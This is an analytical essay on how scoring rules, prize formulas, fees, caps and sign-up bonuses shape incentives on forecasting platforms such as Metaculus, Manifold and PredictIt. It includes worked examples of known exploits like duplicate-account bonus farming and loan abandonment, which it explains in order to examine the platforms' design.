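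Another simulation had 100 entrants and 30 questions, each asking for a number, and ran 20,000 times. The one perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time. In several groups whose forecasts were centered slightly off the truth, including one group of unskilled forecasters, each member did so about 15% of the time. So ten questions may be nearly enough in a field of 31, but 30 are too few in a field of 100, where somebody is bound to get lucky. These results depend on the mix of entrants that Sempere and Lawsen chose. The simulations also didn't let exaggerators choose how many forecasts to distort in longer tournaments, so a determined cheat might do better than the results suggest.

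At most 67 results could affect the ranking in Kaggle's contest, because a knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games. Frongillo and colleagues count 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, but 2,278 is the number of possible pairings among the 68 teams.

Even in a very long contest, a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to understate her confidence. Monroe and colleagues prove this for a contest in which one person knows the true probabilities and everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. Suppose the favored outcome of each event has a 90% chance. If the expert says 90% every time, she beats the others only if more than 70% of the events go the way she expects. If she says 70%, she needs only 60% of them to do so. Saying 70% worsens her expected score but makes her more likely to win.

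This matters less in practice. With 32 events, the honest expert wins more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging gains her almost nothing. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and about the events. They expect this to apply to contests of moderate length, such as geopolitical tournaments, but not to very long ones, where the weaker forecaster falls too far behind.

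### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always give people a strict incentive to be honest. Such a rule can produce only a limited number of results, while there are infinitely many forecasts to choose from, so some dishonest forecast must do as well as the honest one. Their solution is to hold a lottery in which better forecasts buy better odds. With n forecasters and a single question:

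chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (R − average R of the others)

R is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the others' scores. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, by Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), had already used the same comparison to set payments. The formula makes each person's chance of winning a proper score, so exaggerating no longer helps. In the contest with eleven people, the last entrant's chance is 1/11 + (1/11) × (0.70 − 0.79) = 8.3% if she says 100%, compared with 9.1% if she is honest.

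The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. With n entrants, her chance of winning cannot exceed 2/n, or 18% with eleven entrants, even if she is always right and everyone else is always wrong. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but this method guarantees honesty only if forecasters think the questions are unrelated.

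Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions the lottery needs to reliably choose a good forecaster grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters, compared with log n for an ordinary contest among honest people. If there are 100 forecasters and the organizer wants to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best, their formulas show that about 1,500 questions are enough for the ordinary contest and about 440,000 for the lottery. These are worst-case guarantees and real contests may need far fewer, but no platform could run a contest with even a tenth of 440,000 questions. Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise that also chooses the winner partly at random. It needs only about as many questions as an ordinary contest, and the forecasts that give people the best chance of winning are close to their beliefs,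 though not identical.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and they think the randomness is one important reason. It would be hard to tell the top scorer that she had lost a draw. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, commented on a 2020 post by Lawsen and Sempere that the company had tried probabilistic rewards, a looser version of these methods, and that they "seemed somewhat helpful", but he gave no figures.

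Srinivasan and colleagues propose removing luck from the scores instead. A forecaster who gives a 6% chance to an event whose true chance is 5% gets a terrible score if it happens, even though her forecast was nearly right. Their method uses the results of other questions to identify which forecasters to trust, combines those people's forecasts into an estimate of, say, 4%, and scores her against that. On real forecasting data, this predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scoring did. The incentives are harder to analyze, and Srinivasan and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the method makes people honest. The method also penalizes a forecaster for disagreeing with her peers when she is right and they are all wrong.

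### Keeping evidence from rivals

Prizes also discourage people from sharing what they know. Relative scores already do this, but when a prize is at stake, a forecaster who helps a rival can lose money as well as points.

The best direct evidence that forecasters withhold information comes from the top-ten Metaculus forecaster who admitted to commenting less. Sempere and Lawsen observed that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments, but this is weaker evidence because people also leave comments blank to save time. Sempere and Lawsen also worry that, over time, forecasters who share information will help their rivals and fall down the rankings, leaving the top places to people who share less.

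A forecaster could go further and post misleading evidence. The incentive exists, but no case is on record from a scored tournament, and in 2021 Sempere and Lawsen did not consider the problem urgent. The nearest examples are fake polls aimed at election bettors, such as the Kid Rock poll. CSP Polling claimed to have polled several American elections in 2017 and kept publishing after the news site FiveThirtyEight identified it as fake. Sempere and Lawsen give no evidence that its makers profited from bets.

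Lying and withholding information are harder on sites where everyone can see individual forecasts. The Cultivate Labs developer pointed out that if a user argues for one answer while forecasting another, others can see the contradiction. Similarly, when someone with a good record forecasts 100% and leaves the comment blank, it suggests that they know something.

Organizers have tried several ways to get people to share insights, including requiring them to. After a first round with few forecasts, a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress made each participant post at least three comments. This rule didn't guarantee that the comments would be useful, and Sempere and Lawsen report that participants still knew that sharing an insight would cost them money. In its 2026 tournaments for bots, Metaculus requires an explanation with every forecast, and the bots' makers must be willing to share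 their code or describe how it works.

Another is to pay for it. In a student contest with the think tank RAND, Metaculus (2025) set aside $3,000 of a $10,000 pool for thoughtful comments. Someone has to judge which comments are thoughtful, and a persuasive comment can still be wrong. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) tried a more objective test, offering $5,000 in prizes to people who linked related questions on the site. It built a bot for each participant that forecast using their links, and based the prizes on how each bot did compared with one that had no links. A misleading link should lower its author's winnings if it makes the bot's forecasts worse.

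Scoring people as a team would give them a reason to share with their teammates, though not with other teams. Good Judgment credits its success in the intelligence agencies' tournament to selecting forecasters, training them, putting them in teams and combining their forecasts, so we can't tell from its record how much sharing alone contributed. Metaculus said in 2022 that it planned to add teams, but its current competition rules (Metaculus, 2025) ban team accounts unless a particular contest allows them.

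Sempere and Lawsen also suggest paying each person partly for the accuracy of the crowd's forecast, so that everyone gains when one person shares information. But the organizer can't know in advance how much it will have to pay in total. If it instead divides a fixed budget according to these scores, any extra money for one forecaster again comes out of the others' payments, which removes the reason to share.

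### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus splits prize pools among forecasters, but its 2021 formula, based on the exponential of a forecaster's total score, still produced lopsided payouts. Sylvain wrote in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, which announced a replacement in March 2024, that one user had won more than 90% of the pool in some tournaments, which discouraged anyone who fell behind early.

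The new formula squares each person's total Peer score. Prizes are proportional to the result, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. For example, totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 would earn $762, $190 and $48 from a $1,000 pool. In the companion post *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that prizes proportional to the plain total would have been too flat, with everyone getting a tiny share. When Metaculus applied the new formula to past tournaments, the top forecaster's average share fell from 41% to 21%, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%.

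Squaring also increases the penalty for skipping questions. Someone who joins halfway through and earns half the points gets a quarter of the prize, compared with about 39% before. Organizers can't distort the prizes by adding easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, because everyone gives the same answer and so gets a Peer score of zero.

The new formula is not better in every respect. Here is what the eleventh forecaster could expect to win in the one-question contest, as a share of the prize, under four different rules:

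| Prize rule | If she says 70% | If she says 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Best score takes everything | 9.1% | 70% |
| Lottery | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Metaculus, 2021 formula | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| Metaculus, 2024 formula | 0% | 70% |

Suppose a forecaster's competitors all say 70%. Under the 2024 formula, if she also says 70%, everyone has a Peer score of zero and nobody earns a prize. If she says 100% and the event happens, she has the only positive score and takes the whole pool. Metaculus would cap her forecast at 99.9%, but that makes almost no difference. The 2021 formula handles this case well, but not every case. For example, if she believed the probability was 80% while the others said 70%, she could expect 9.5% of the pool for an honest forecast and 10% for saying 100%.

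Metaculus says the 2024 formula is "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. The expected square of a total equals the square of its average plus its variance, so luck adds to a forecaster's expected prize, but it adds proportionally less when there are more questions. Suppose a forecaster averages +10 per question, with a standard deviation of 50. Over 25 questions, her total has an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 250, so luck contributes as much as skill and she has a reason to take more risks. Over 400 questions, the figures are 4,000 and 1,000, and luck contributes only a sixteenth as much as skill.

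By this measure, the bot tournaments do well, with 300 to 500 questions each, according to Metaculus (2026). The Metaculus Cup does less well because it adds only about four questions a week over four months, or roughly 70 in all. Under the same assumptions, luck would contribute more than a third as much as skill. Related questions further increase the effect of luck, though Metaculus gives some of them less weight.

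These rules were still in force as of August 2026, but Metaculus had added a $50 minimum prize to save on administration. Money from smaller prizes goes to people with higher scores. This creates a small version of the original problem, since someone on course for $40 has nothing to lose by gambling.

Basing prizes on the forecasts in place on a fixed date removes some of the reasons for secrecy. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) divided $10,000 according to the forecasts people had in place on January 17. Sharing evidence after that date could no longer reduce anyone's prize money, although it could still lose them points on Metaculus's other leaderboards.

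There is good evidence that the 2024 formula spreads prizes more evenly, which was its main purpose. Its effect on the honesty of forecasts is unknown. Metaculus tested it on forecasts people made under the old rules, so the test can't show how they would have forecast under the new ones.

Play-money markets have the same problem when they reward the traders at the top of a leaderboard. A trader in tenth place with a week to go may do best by staking everything on a long shot, even at a bad price. Witkowski and colleagues note that an operator could instead draw one winner at random, with each trader's chance proportional to their balance. Traders would then aim to maximize their expected balance, provided that nobody could take money out of the system.

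## Setting a market's pricing, liquidity and fees

In a prediction market, the pricing formula determines what each bet earns. A poor formula can let traders earn more by waiting for the news or finding a flaw in the code than by correcting the price. Manifold is the best-documented case because it published its formulas and rewarded users who reported problems with them.

Manifold's founders, Grugett, Grugett and Chen, wanted anyone to be able to ask a question, however obscure. *ACX Grant*, their grant application to Scott Alexander's blog, proposed an automated market maker instead of an order book because many of these questions would attract few traders. They then had to choose the market maker's formula.

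### Sharing the pot

Their first choice was based on racetrack betting. In a parimutuel system, all the stakes go into one pot, which the winning bettors divide. In *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, Pennock (2004) gives an example in which people bet $800 on A and $200 on B. If A wins, every dollar bet on A pays $1.25, no matter when the bettor placed it. The best time to bet is therefore just before the race, when most of the information is out.

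Pennock's dynamic version rewards people for betting early. Bettors buy shares in the pot, and each side's shares become more expensive as more people buy them. The operator risks only the money it puts in at the start, because the rest of the winnings come from other bettors.

Grugett, in *A brief technical overview of Manifold Markets' Dynamic Parimutuel (DPM) betting system*, gives the formulas that Manifold used:

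price of Yes = y² / (y² + n²)

total staked = √(y² + n²)

Here y and n are the numbers of Yes and No shares in existence. A bet buys the number of shares that raises the second figure by the amount of the bet.

Suppose the creator of a market puts in 100 mana at a price of 50%, so that y and n both start at 70.7. Ann bets 50 mana on Yes. The total rises to 150, so y must rise to 132.3. Ann gets 61.6 shares, and the price rises to 78%. She now owns 46.5% of the Yes shares. If nobody else bets and the answer is Yes, she will receive 46.5% of the pot, or 69.8 mana, for a profit of about 20.

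Before the market closes, a news report shows that the answer is Yes, and Ben bets 500 mana on Yes. The price rises to 99%. Ann's payout falls to 62 mana and her profit to 12, while Ben makes 17 mana by betting on an outcome that was already public.

This possibility distorts the price long before Ben arrives. For a small bet at price P, a share costs √P and pays 1/√F, where F is the final price. At 50%, a share costs 0.71 mana and appears to pay 1.41, double the buyer's money. But if the event happens, the news will probably push the price close to 100% before the market closes, and the share will then pay only about 1. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect to get back 0.70 mana for every 0.71 she spends, so she shouldn't buy, even though she thinks the price is 20 points too low. The same reasoning applies to No, so the price could stay at 50% even if every trader agreed that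 the chance was 30%, or that it was 70%.

Pennock knew that to read a probability from the price, he had to assume that the current payout per share was the best estimate of the final payout if the event happened. He thought this might be true under reasonable conditions but hadn't been able to prove it.

He also warned that in one version of his system, someone could bet on the right outcome and still lose money. Manifold's formulas avoid this when all the money in them is real, since a share never costs more than 1 mana or pays less than 1. But the original version included 100 imaginary mana when calculating prices and left it out of the payouts. If the creator put in almost nothing and two people each bet 50 mana on Yes, one after the other, they would split a pot of about 100 mana if Yes won. The second person, who paid more per share, would get back only about 47.

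In March 2022 Manifold gave 10,000 mana to a user, Kevin Zielnicki, for a blog post identifying problems with its parimutuel system. According to *Bounties*, Manifold's public list of such rewards, his criticism led the company to adopt a different mechanism. The list doesn't explain his argument, but Manifold said the main benefit of the replacement was that traders would know their payout when they bought.

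### Fixing the payout

The new system applied to yes-or-no markets created after March 15, 2022, as Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains. Manifold took the idea from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange on which a program trades from a pool of two assets and keeps the product of their quantities constant. In a prediction market, the two assets are Yes and No shares:

y × n = k

price of Yes = n / (y + n)

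This time y and n are the shares in the market maker's pool, not the ones that traders hold. Ignoring fees, Ann's bet would work like this:

1. The creator's 100 mana becomes 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares in the pool. The price is 50% and k is 10,000.
2. Ann bets 50 mana on Yes. This creates 50 new shares of each kind, so there are now 150 of each.
3. The pool keeps all 150 No shares. To bring the product back to 10,000, it must keep 66.7 Yes shares, so Ann gets the other 83.3.
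4. The new price is 150/216.7, or 69%.

If the answer is Yes, Ann receives 83.3 mana, whatever anyone else does afterwards. She no longer has to guess how many people will join her side, so she can profit from buying whenever she thinks the price is too low.

The new system didn't stop Ben from profiting. If he bets 500 mana after the news, he makes 51 mana, three times as much as before, but his profit now comes from the creator's subsidy instead of Ann's winnings. According to *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, markets tend to stay open after the answer is public, so people can reliably profit by reacting to comments on the site.

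The constant-product rule also wastes money when a question starts far from 50%. Suppose a creator has 100 mana and thinks the chance of Yes is 10%. Her mana buys 100 shares of each kind, but a pool with 100 Yes shares needs only 11.1 No shares for a price of 10%. The other 88.9 No shares add no liquidity.

A user called Pepe suggested a solution, for which Manifold paid another 10,000 mana. The market maker holds a weighted version of the product constant:

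y^w × n^(1−w) = k

price of Yes = w × n / (w × n + (1 − w) × y)

The weight w is the starting probability the creator chooses. With w = 0.1, the pool can hold all 100 shares of each kind and still give a price of 10%. A 10-mana bet on Yes then moves the price to 22%, compared with 29% under the simple rule. When w is 0.5, the two rules are the same.

More liquidity gives traders more to gain from correcting a price, but they also have to bet more to correct it, so it doesn't always improve accuracy. Manifold advised users to check that the price was roughly right before adding a subsidy. A trader's review of the site, *Manifold Markets* (2024), found that the market maker seemed to start at 50% and that prices were slow to move where few people traded.

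Manifold has since worked on a new version of the parimutuel system, in an undated technical document that was online by June 2026. It uses the same two formulas, without the imaginary money, and adds limit orders, which are offers to trade only at a stated price. In a companion document, Manifold describes how to convert such a market to fixed payouts once the amount at stake passes a threshold. Each trader would receive tokens equal to their current share of the pot:

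Yes tokens = (trader's Yes shares / all Yes shares) × total staked

If the conversion happened right after Ann's bet, she would get 69.8 tokens, each worth 1 mana if the answer is Yes. Ben could no longer reduce her payout. The tokens on each side would add up to 150, the amount already in the pot, so Manifold wouldn't need to add money. The creator's tokens would supply the new market maker's pool.

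The design may be attractive because parimutuel markets are cheaper to subsidise. Ann and Ben together took 29 of the creator's 100 mana under the parimutuel system and 85 under fixed payouts. However, early traders would again have uncertain payouts until the market reached the threshold. A trader who wanted to lock in a good payout could also place a bet just to trigger the conversion. It is unclear whether Manifold has put the design into use. In April 2026, Manifold still told users in its FAQ that their potential profit was fixed when they placed a trade.

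### Paying people to report exploits

A sound formula doesn't help if the code lets people get around it. Manifold's list of bounties includes five rewards for flaws that users reported in 2022:

| Date of award | Flaw | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Trades with negative amounts | $50 |
| June 14 | Withdrawing liquidity | 10,000 mana |
| June 14 | A potential exploit that Manifold kept secret | 5,000 mana |
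| October 7 | Unlimited mana through limit orders | 18,000 mana, shared by five people |
| October 7 | Liquidity in the market maker | 15,000 mana, shared by three people |

Only the first comes with an explanation. A user called Duncan found that the site accepted negative numbers for the size of a trade. Manifold didn't describe what someone could gain from this, but if the code subtracted the cost of a trade from the buyer's balance, a purchase of minus 50 mana would have added 50 mana to it. The usual patch for this sort of bug is to reject any amount that isn't positive.

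The June exploit came from a feature that let people add mana to a market's pool and later take their shares out. Manifold called the exploit an "infinite money glitch" and said it had fixed it. Withdrawals are difficult to program because the pool's contents change with every trade. After Ann's bet, for example, the creator's original 100 shares of each kind had become 66.7 Yes and 150 No. Manifold didn't publish which calculation went wrong. By April 2026 it no longer allowed withdrawals, so people who subsidised a market had to wait until it resolved to get back whatever was left. This rule prevents any exploit that depends on withdrawing early, although Manifold hasn't linked it to the 2022 report.

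Limit orders caused the most serious problem in October. If someone has offered to buy No at 30%, a large purchase of Yes will raise the price to 30% and then trade against that offer until it runs out. The site fills limit orders first and sends the rest of the trade to the market maker, so one purchase can involve several people's balances as well as the pool. Manifold revealed only that the exploit used limit orders and could create unlimited mana. It gave even less detail about the second October flaw.

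The bounties seem to have been good value. The four rewards in mana totaled 48,000, enough to cover the creation fee on 480 markets at the time. Someone with unlimited mana could have set prices across the whole site, and the people who discovered how to get it told the company privately. They can't have done so just for the mana, since the exploit offered more than any bounty. Public credit and an interest in the site's success probably mattered more. A real-money exchange couldn't rely on those motives, because its users could withdraw what they stole.

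The list can't show how many people found an exploit and kept quiet. Fixing one flaw also didn't prevent similar ones. A second way to create unlimited mana turned up four months after the first. Manifold published so few details that other operators can't use the list to check their own code.

Bounties are also less useful against cheating that doesn't depend on a bug. Several of Manifold's all-time highest earners used duplicate accounts, according to *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, and the list has no reward for reporting them. A user who opens a second account is using the software as designed, so the operator has to detect the behavior itself.

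Finally, reporting a flaw only helps if the operator acts on the report. When Manifold introduced multiple-choice markets in 2023, it fixed the weight w at 0.5 for every answer, which brought back the waste that Pepe's formula had removed. In *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), the Manifold user Eliza gave the example of a market with three answers priced at 80%, 10% and 10%. Adding 1,000 mana raised the pool's value by only 377 mana, because the site deleted 778 Yes shares in the leading answer, worth the other 623.

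One commenter had been pushing prices to the right level before adding subsidies, as Manifold's guide recommended. This works in a yes-or-no market, but in a multiple-choice market it increased his losses. When a multiple-choice market resolved, a second flaw destroyed any subsidy that the site hadn't yet released into the pool. Users had reported this flaw in October 2023, but it was still there two years later, when it contributed to one market creator's loss of at least 3,000 mana.

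Neither flaw was an exploit, because nobody gained from it, and this may be why both lasted. A bug that creates mana threatens the whole site, while one that destroys mana directly hurts only the few people who fund markets. The loss also makes prices less accurate, because traders have less reason to correct them when a market has less subsidy.

### Fees and caps on PredictIt

PredictIt's main pricing problem was that its fees and limits made many wrong prices unprofitable to correct. This was already known, so a bounty for reporting it wouldn't have helped. *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems* (Sempere, 2020) lists it among the ways platforms fail to reward accuracy.

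Any fee has some effect of this kind. In 2022 Manifold charged 10% of a bet multiplied by the chance that it would lose, and gave the money to the market's creator. At a price of 50%, the fee was 5% of the bet, so a trader had to believe the chance of Yes was more than 52.6% to expect a profit from buying it.

The effect is worse in conditional markets, which refund traders if a stated condition isn't met. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* points out that Manifold kept its share of the fees after a refund. If everyone knew a condition wouldn't be met, anyone who corrected the price was certain to lose about 1%.

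PredictIt charged much more. It took 10% of the profit on each winning bet, without subtracting losses on other bets, and another 5% when customers withdrew their money. It also capped each person's investment in a contract at $850, according to Brookings' *Political prediction markets*.

*Limits of Current US Prediction Markets (PredictIt Case Study)*, which a finance worker posted under the name aphyer in July 2020, calculates how PredictIt's fees affected bets on the coming presidential election. A share that paid $1 if Donald Trump won cost 40 cents, and a share that paid $1 if he lost cost 61 cents. If Trump won, someone who had bought the first share would make a profit of 60 cents, of which PredictIt would take 6. She would have 94 cents left, or 89.3 cents after the withdrawal fee. To expect to break even, she had to believe that Trump's chance of winning was at least 40/89.3, or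 44.8%.

The same calculation for the other share gives the bottom of the range. Here is how each cost widens the range of beliefs on which nobody could make money:

| Costs included | Lowest belief | Highest belief |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 39% | 40% |
| Plus 10% of profits | 36.5% | 42.6% |
| Plus 5% on withdrawal | 33.2% | 44.8% |
| Plus a 2% return forgone by November | 31.8% | 45.7% |

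For someone who paid 35% tax on her winnings and couldn't deduct her losses, the range ran from below 25% to above 50%.

A commenter made the same calculation for Betfair, a British exchange that charged 2% of profits and nothing for withdrawals, and got a range of only 35.0% to 36.4%. So Betfair's traders thought Trump's chance was four or five points lower than PredictIt's price implied, and a PredictIt customer who agreed with them had no reason to bet. PredictIt's fees were enough to preserve this gap, though they didn't necessarily create it, since several cryptocurrency markets with different rules also had Trump at about 40%.

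Fees could even keep traders from correcting prices that could not all be right. Suppose exactly one of four candidates will win, and each has a Yes price of 27 cents. The prices imply a total chance of 108%, so at least one must be too high. A trader could buy No on all four at 73 cents each, for $2.92. Three of those shares are certain to pay out a total of $3, for a profit of 8 cents before fees. But the 10% fee applies to the 27-cent profit on each winning share, which comes to 8.1 cents on three shares. The trader therefore loses a tenth of a cent, even before the withdrawal fee.

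The cap reduced the incentive further. According to aphyer, who put the limit at $800, someone who invested that much believing Trump's chance was 50% could expect to make about $75 before tax. That wouldn't pay for much research. On an ordinary exchange, a few well-informed people can correct a price by betting heavily, but on PredictIt many people had to reach the right answer separately.

Some traders thought this was too pessimistic. A student replied that he had made about $30,000 on PredictIt in five months, and guessed that between 10 and 100 people made more than $100,000 a year. Regular traders could spread the withdrawal fee over many bets and profit from price swings without waiting for the election. Skilled people therefore had reasons to use the site, but they may have left small errors uncorrected, since they could choose the markets with the largest ones.

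PredictIt wasn't free to remove the cap, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had allowed it to operate since 2014 only as a small academic project. In August 2022 the regulator ordered it to close by February 2023, without a public explanation. *Forecasting the Future of Election Prediction Markets*, a news article from that autumn, suggested that one reason may have been PredictIt's popularity, since trading had sometimes exceeded the agreed limits.

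PredictIt sued, and in July 2023 a federal appeals court blocked the closure. Two years later the regulator let it raise the cap to $3,500 and exceed the previous maximum of 5,000 traders per contract. At 2020 prices and fees, the higher cap would have increased the expected profit in aphyer's example from about $75 to about $330. But it would not have helped someone who thought Trump's chance was 43%, because after fees a bet of any size would have had an expected loss.

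## Paying people to take part: bonuses, duplicate accounts and wash trading

PredictIt's fees and caps kept people from trading, but most young platforms struggle to get anyone to trade at all, so many reward activity. Manifold has given away play money since it started, and many of Polymarket's users seem to have traded in the hope of receiving a valuable token. Such rewards depend on things a computer can count, such as accounts, bets and shares traded, and people can produce all of these without knowing anything about the future.

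### Free mana

Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) promised 1,000 mana to anyone who opened an account, and the site has changed its rewards several times since. Here are the main ones that Manifold offered in a later FAQ, written before it overhauled its economy in 2024, and those that Manifold offered in April 2026:

| Activity | Mana before the 2024 overhaul | Mana in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | 500 | 1,000 |
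| Verifying a phone number | none | 1,000 |
| Referring a new user | 250 | 1,000 |
| Betting every day | 10 a day, rising to 50 | 5 a day, rising to 25 |
| Creating a market | 5 per trader, for up to 100 traders | 100 a week |

Until the overhaul, users could turn 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity, even if they had received the mana for free and never made a bet. Someone who referred ten duplicate accounts of her own would have gained 5,000 mana in sign-up grants and 2,500 in referral bonuses, enough to donate $75. Each duplicate had to make one trade before the referral counted. If it traded in a market she had created, she earned another 5 mana.

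She could move the mana to her main account through a thin market. Suppose she creates a question that she knows will resolve No. Her duplicate pays 90 mana for 100 Yes shares, and her main account pays 10 mana for the matching 100 No shares. The site then shows a 90% chance of Yes until the question resolves. At that point, her main account collects 100 mana, so 90 mana has moved to it from the duplicate.

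Users don't need a duplicate account to profit from streak bonuses. Under the older rules, someone who bet every day reached the top rate on the ninth day and then earned about 18,000 mana a year, or $180 for charity, however small or careless the bets were. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), users calculated that a membership costing 500 mana a month would leave a member who completed every daily and weekly task 164 mana ahead every 30 days, because it raised the rewards for those tasks by half.

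The bonus for attracting traders was easier to abuse on a larger scale. Manifold's undated *Guidance for running a market* describes a version that paid creators 5 mana for each of the first 50 traders and 1 mana for each later one, up to 10,000. The site also added 20 mana to the market maker's pool for each of the first 50 traders and 5 for each later one.

Fifty duplicate accounts would therefore earn their owner 250 mana and put 1,000 mana of the site's money into her market. Suppose this money gave the pool 1,000 shares of each kind, at a price of 50%, and she knew the answer was Yes. Under the fixed-payout formula, she could spend 2,000 mana to buy 2,667 Yes shares, pushing the price to 90%. She would make a profit of 667 mana, all of it from the site.

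In 2025 a Manifold user proposed that the site pay people to trade in markets with few traders, possibly by adjusting the streak bonus. Another user objected that this might reward low-quality markets that exist only to attract bets, because markets nobody cares about are the easiest to create.

### Borrowing and walking away

Manifold also lends mana to people who have made long-term bets. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains why, using the example of a market with a 3% chance of Jesus returning in 2026. A trader who is certain he won't return has to tie up 97 mana, perhaps for a year, to gain 3. The trader can probably do better by betting on something that resolves next week, so the price stays too high.

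Under the older rules, the site gave bettors a daily interest-free loan of 2% of whatever part of a bet it had not yet lent back, and it collected the loans when the market resolved. Someone who bet 1,000 mana received 20 on the first day, 19.60 on the second and about 867 in total within 100 days.

Loans are risky for a site that can't stop people from abandoning their accounts. In a simplified example, a user has two accounts with 1,000 mana each, borrows another 1,000 on each, and bets 2,000 on Yes with one and 2,000 on No with the other. The winning account receives 4,000 mana and repays its loan, which leaves 3,000. The user abandons the losing account, which still owes 1,000. She started with 2,000 mana and ends with 3,000, whichever way the question resolves.

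### Whales versus Minnows

In 2023 a user called Isaac King created a market called Whales vs. Minnows. It resolved Yes only if the number of Yes shares was more than a large fixed multiple of the number of people holding No shares. A whale, meaning a trader with a big balance, could help Yes by buying shares, while a minnow could help No just by opening an account and buying a single share.

This market was self-referential, meaning that it resolved according to what happened in the market itself. Readers could learn nothing about the outside world from its price. Traders had to guess how much mana the whales would spend and how many people the minnows could recruit, and they could affect the outcome by spending or recruiting more.

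The rules counted people on one side, so an extra account there was worth as much as a large amount of mana on the other, and participants bought accounts. One user put about $30,000 of his own money into the contest. At the official rate, that bought 3 million mana, equal to 6,000 sign-up grants of 500 mana each. Manifold refunded about $25,000 of it.

The refund reduced the harm to one person but didn't undo the market's effect on everyone else's balances. According to a frequent trader on the site, Manifold's top trader at the time had made half of his total profit from that market. The winners' bigger balances also gave them more influence over unrelated forecasts, though they may lose that influence if they forecast badly. The frequent trader reported that the biggest winner later lost everything he had gained, while the runner-up was among the best forecasters on ordinary questions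 anyway.

Manifold afterwards hid this sort of market from its listings and stopped counting the profits towards its main ranking of traders. Its guidance for creators also lets moderators act against self-referential markets, coin flips and questions that can resolve only one way. They can make such a market "unranked", so that it no longer counts towards Manifold's competitive leagues, and can separately stop the bonuses for attracting traders. A question such as "Will I eat pizza tonight?" can also become unranked, unless the creator doesn't trade on it, gives friends no advantage and says in advance what evidence will settle it.

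These rules don't ban such markets, which some users enjoy, but they remove most of the reward for creating them. Enforcement depends on moderators noticing a market, and its creator keeps any bonuses already paid. The same trader says large markets of this kind had mostly disappeared by mid-2024. A small one whose creator collects the bonuses within a day may well go unnoticed.

### The devaluation of mana

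All this free mana became a financial problem when Manifold decided to offer cash prizes. In April 2024 it announced that from May 1 a dollar would correspond to 1,000 mana instead of 100. In *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, Thunberg (2024) urged users to give their balances to charity before the change cut their value to a tenth.

Austin Chen, a co-founder who had just left the company, gave the figures in a reply to Thunberg. Users held about $1.2 million of mana at the old rate, and Manifold had about $1.5 million in the bank. If Manifold honored that rate, cash prizes might use up most of its money. At the new rate, the same mana was worth $120,000.

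Chen said the problem came from "printing mana for bonuses and subsidies" to encourage people to use the site. He defended the original policy by pointing out that PayPal had attracted its first customers by giving each of them $10. He thought the new exchange rate was a terrible solution and was still trying to talk his co-founders out of it. He argued that users rarely cashed out, so the company didn't need enough money to pay them all at once.

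Commenters on Thunberg's post were not convinced. One pointed out that users had left their mana on the site because the returns there were unsustainably high. Another noted that few people could do anything with mana except donate it, so their behavior was weak evidence of what they would do once it was worth cash. This seems right to me given the incentives, since a sign-up grant that people ignore in play money becomes worth collecting in bulk when they can withdraw it.

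In *Why pivot*, Manifold denied that the change was a devaluation. It said nobody was financially worse off, because users could first donate their full balances, even above the usual site-wide limit of $10,000 a month. It also lent mana to people whose balances were tied up in bets so they could donate in time. But for anyone who missed the deadline, mana lost 90% of its donation value, which is a devaluation in the ordinary sense.

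The cash prizes relied on American sweepstakes law. Alexander's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) explains that customers buy points, receive sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, bet the tokens and exchange their winnings for money. To count as a sweepstake, the scheme must also give tokens to people who pay nothing. Chumba Casino, which uses the same model, sends $5 of tokens to anyone who mails in a handwritten postcard. Alexander put the profit at about $4 a card after materials and postage, so making $1,000 would take 250 cards. The casino's main protection against people farming this legally required bonus was that collecting it was tedious.

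By March 2025 Manifold had told its investors it was closing the sweepstakes and returning to play money. Regulators had become more relaxed about election and sports markets, so the sweepstakes workaround had lost its main advantage. In January 2026 users were again quoting about 100 mana to the dollar.

### What the 2024 overhaul fixed

The overhaul changed much more than the exchange rate. Creators now had to fund their own markets, and the site stopped making loans. Some time afterwards, a user with a 400-day betting streak, who spent only a minute or two a day on the site, wrote the critical Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned in the last section. It listed six ways that people could gain mana without being good forecasters. The frequent trader quoted above replied that only about one and a half of them still mattered:

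| Criticism | Reply | Situation by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold wants bad forecasters to keep paying to play | True of any market that takes real money, and bad traders attract good ones | Unchanged; Manifold still sells mana |
| It pays for engaging questions, which may not be useful | Creators now fund their own markets and earn only a small share of the fees | Partly back, through the weekly reward for creating a market |
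| Rich traders profit from self-referential markets | Manifold hides them and leaves them out of its rankings | Mostly fixed |
| People profit by betting on their own behavior | The profit no longer comes from new mana | Still possible at other traders' expense |
| People borrow, lose and start again with a new account | Manifold has stopped making loans | Loans are back, with limits |
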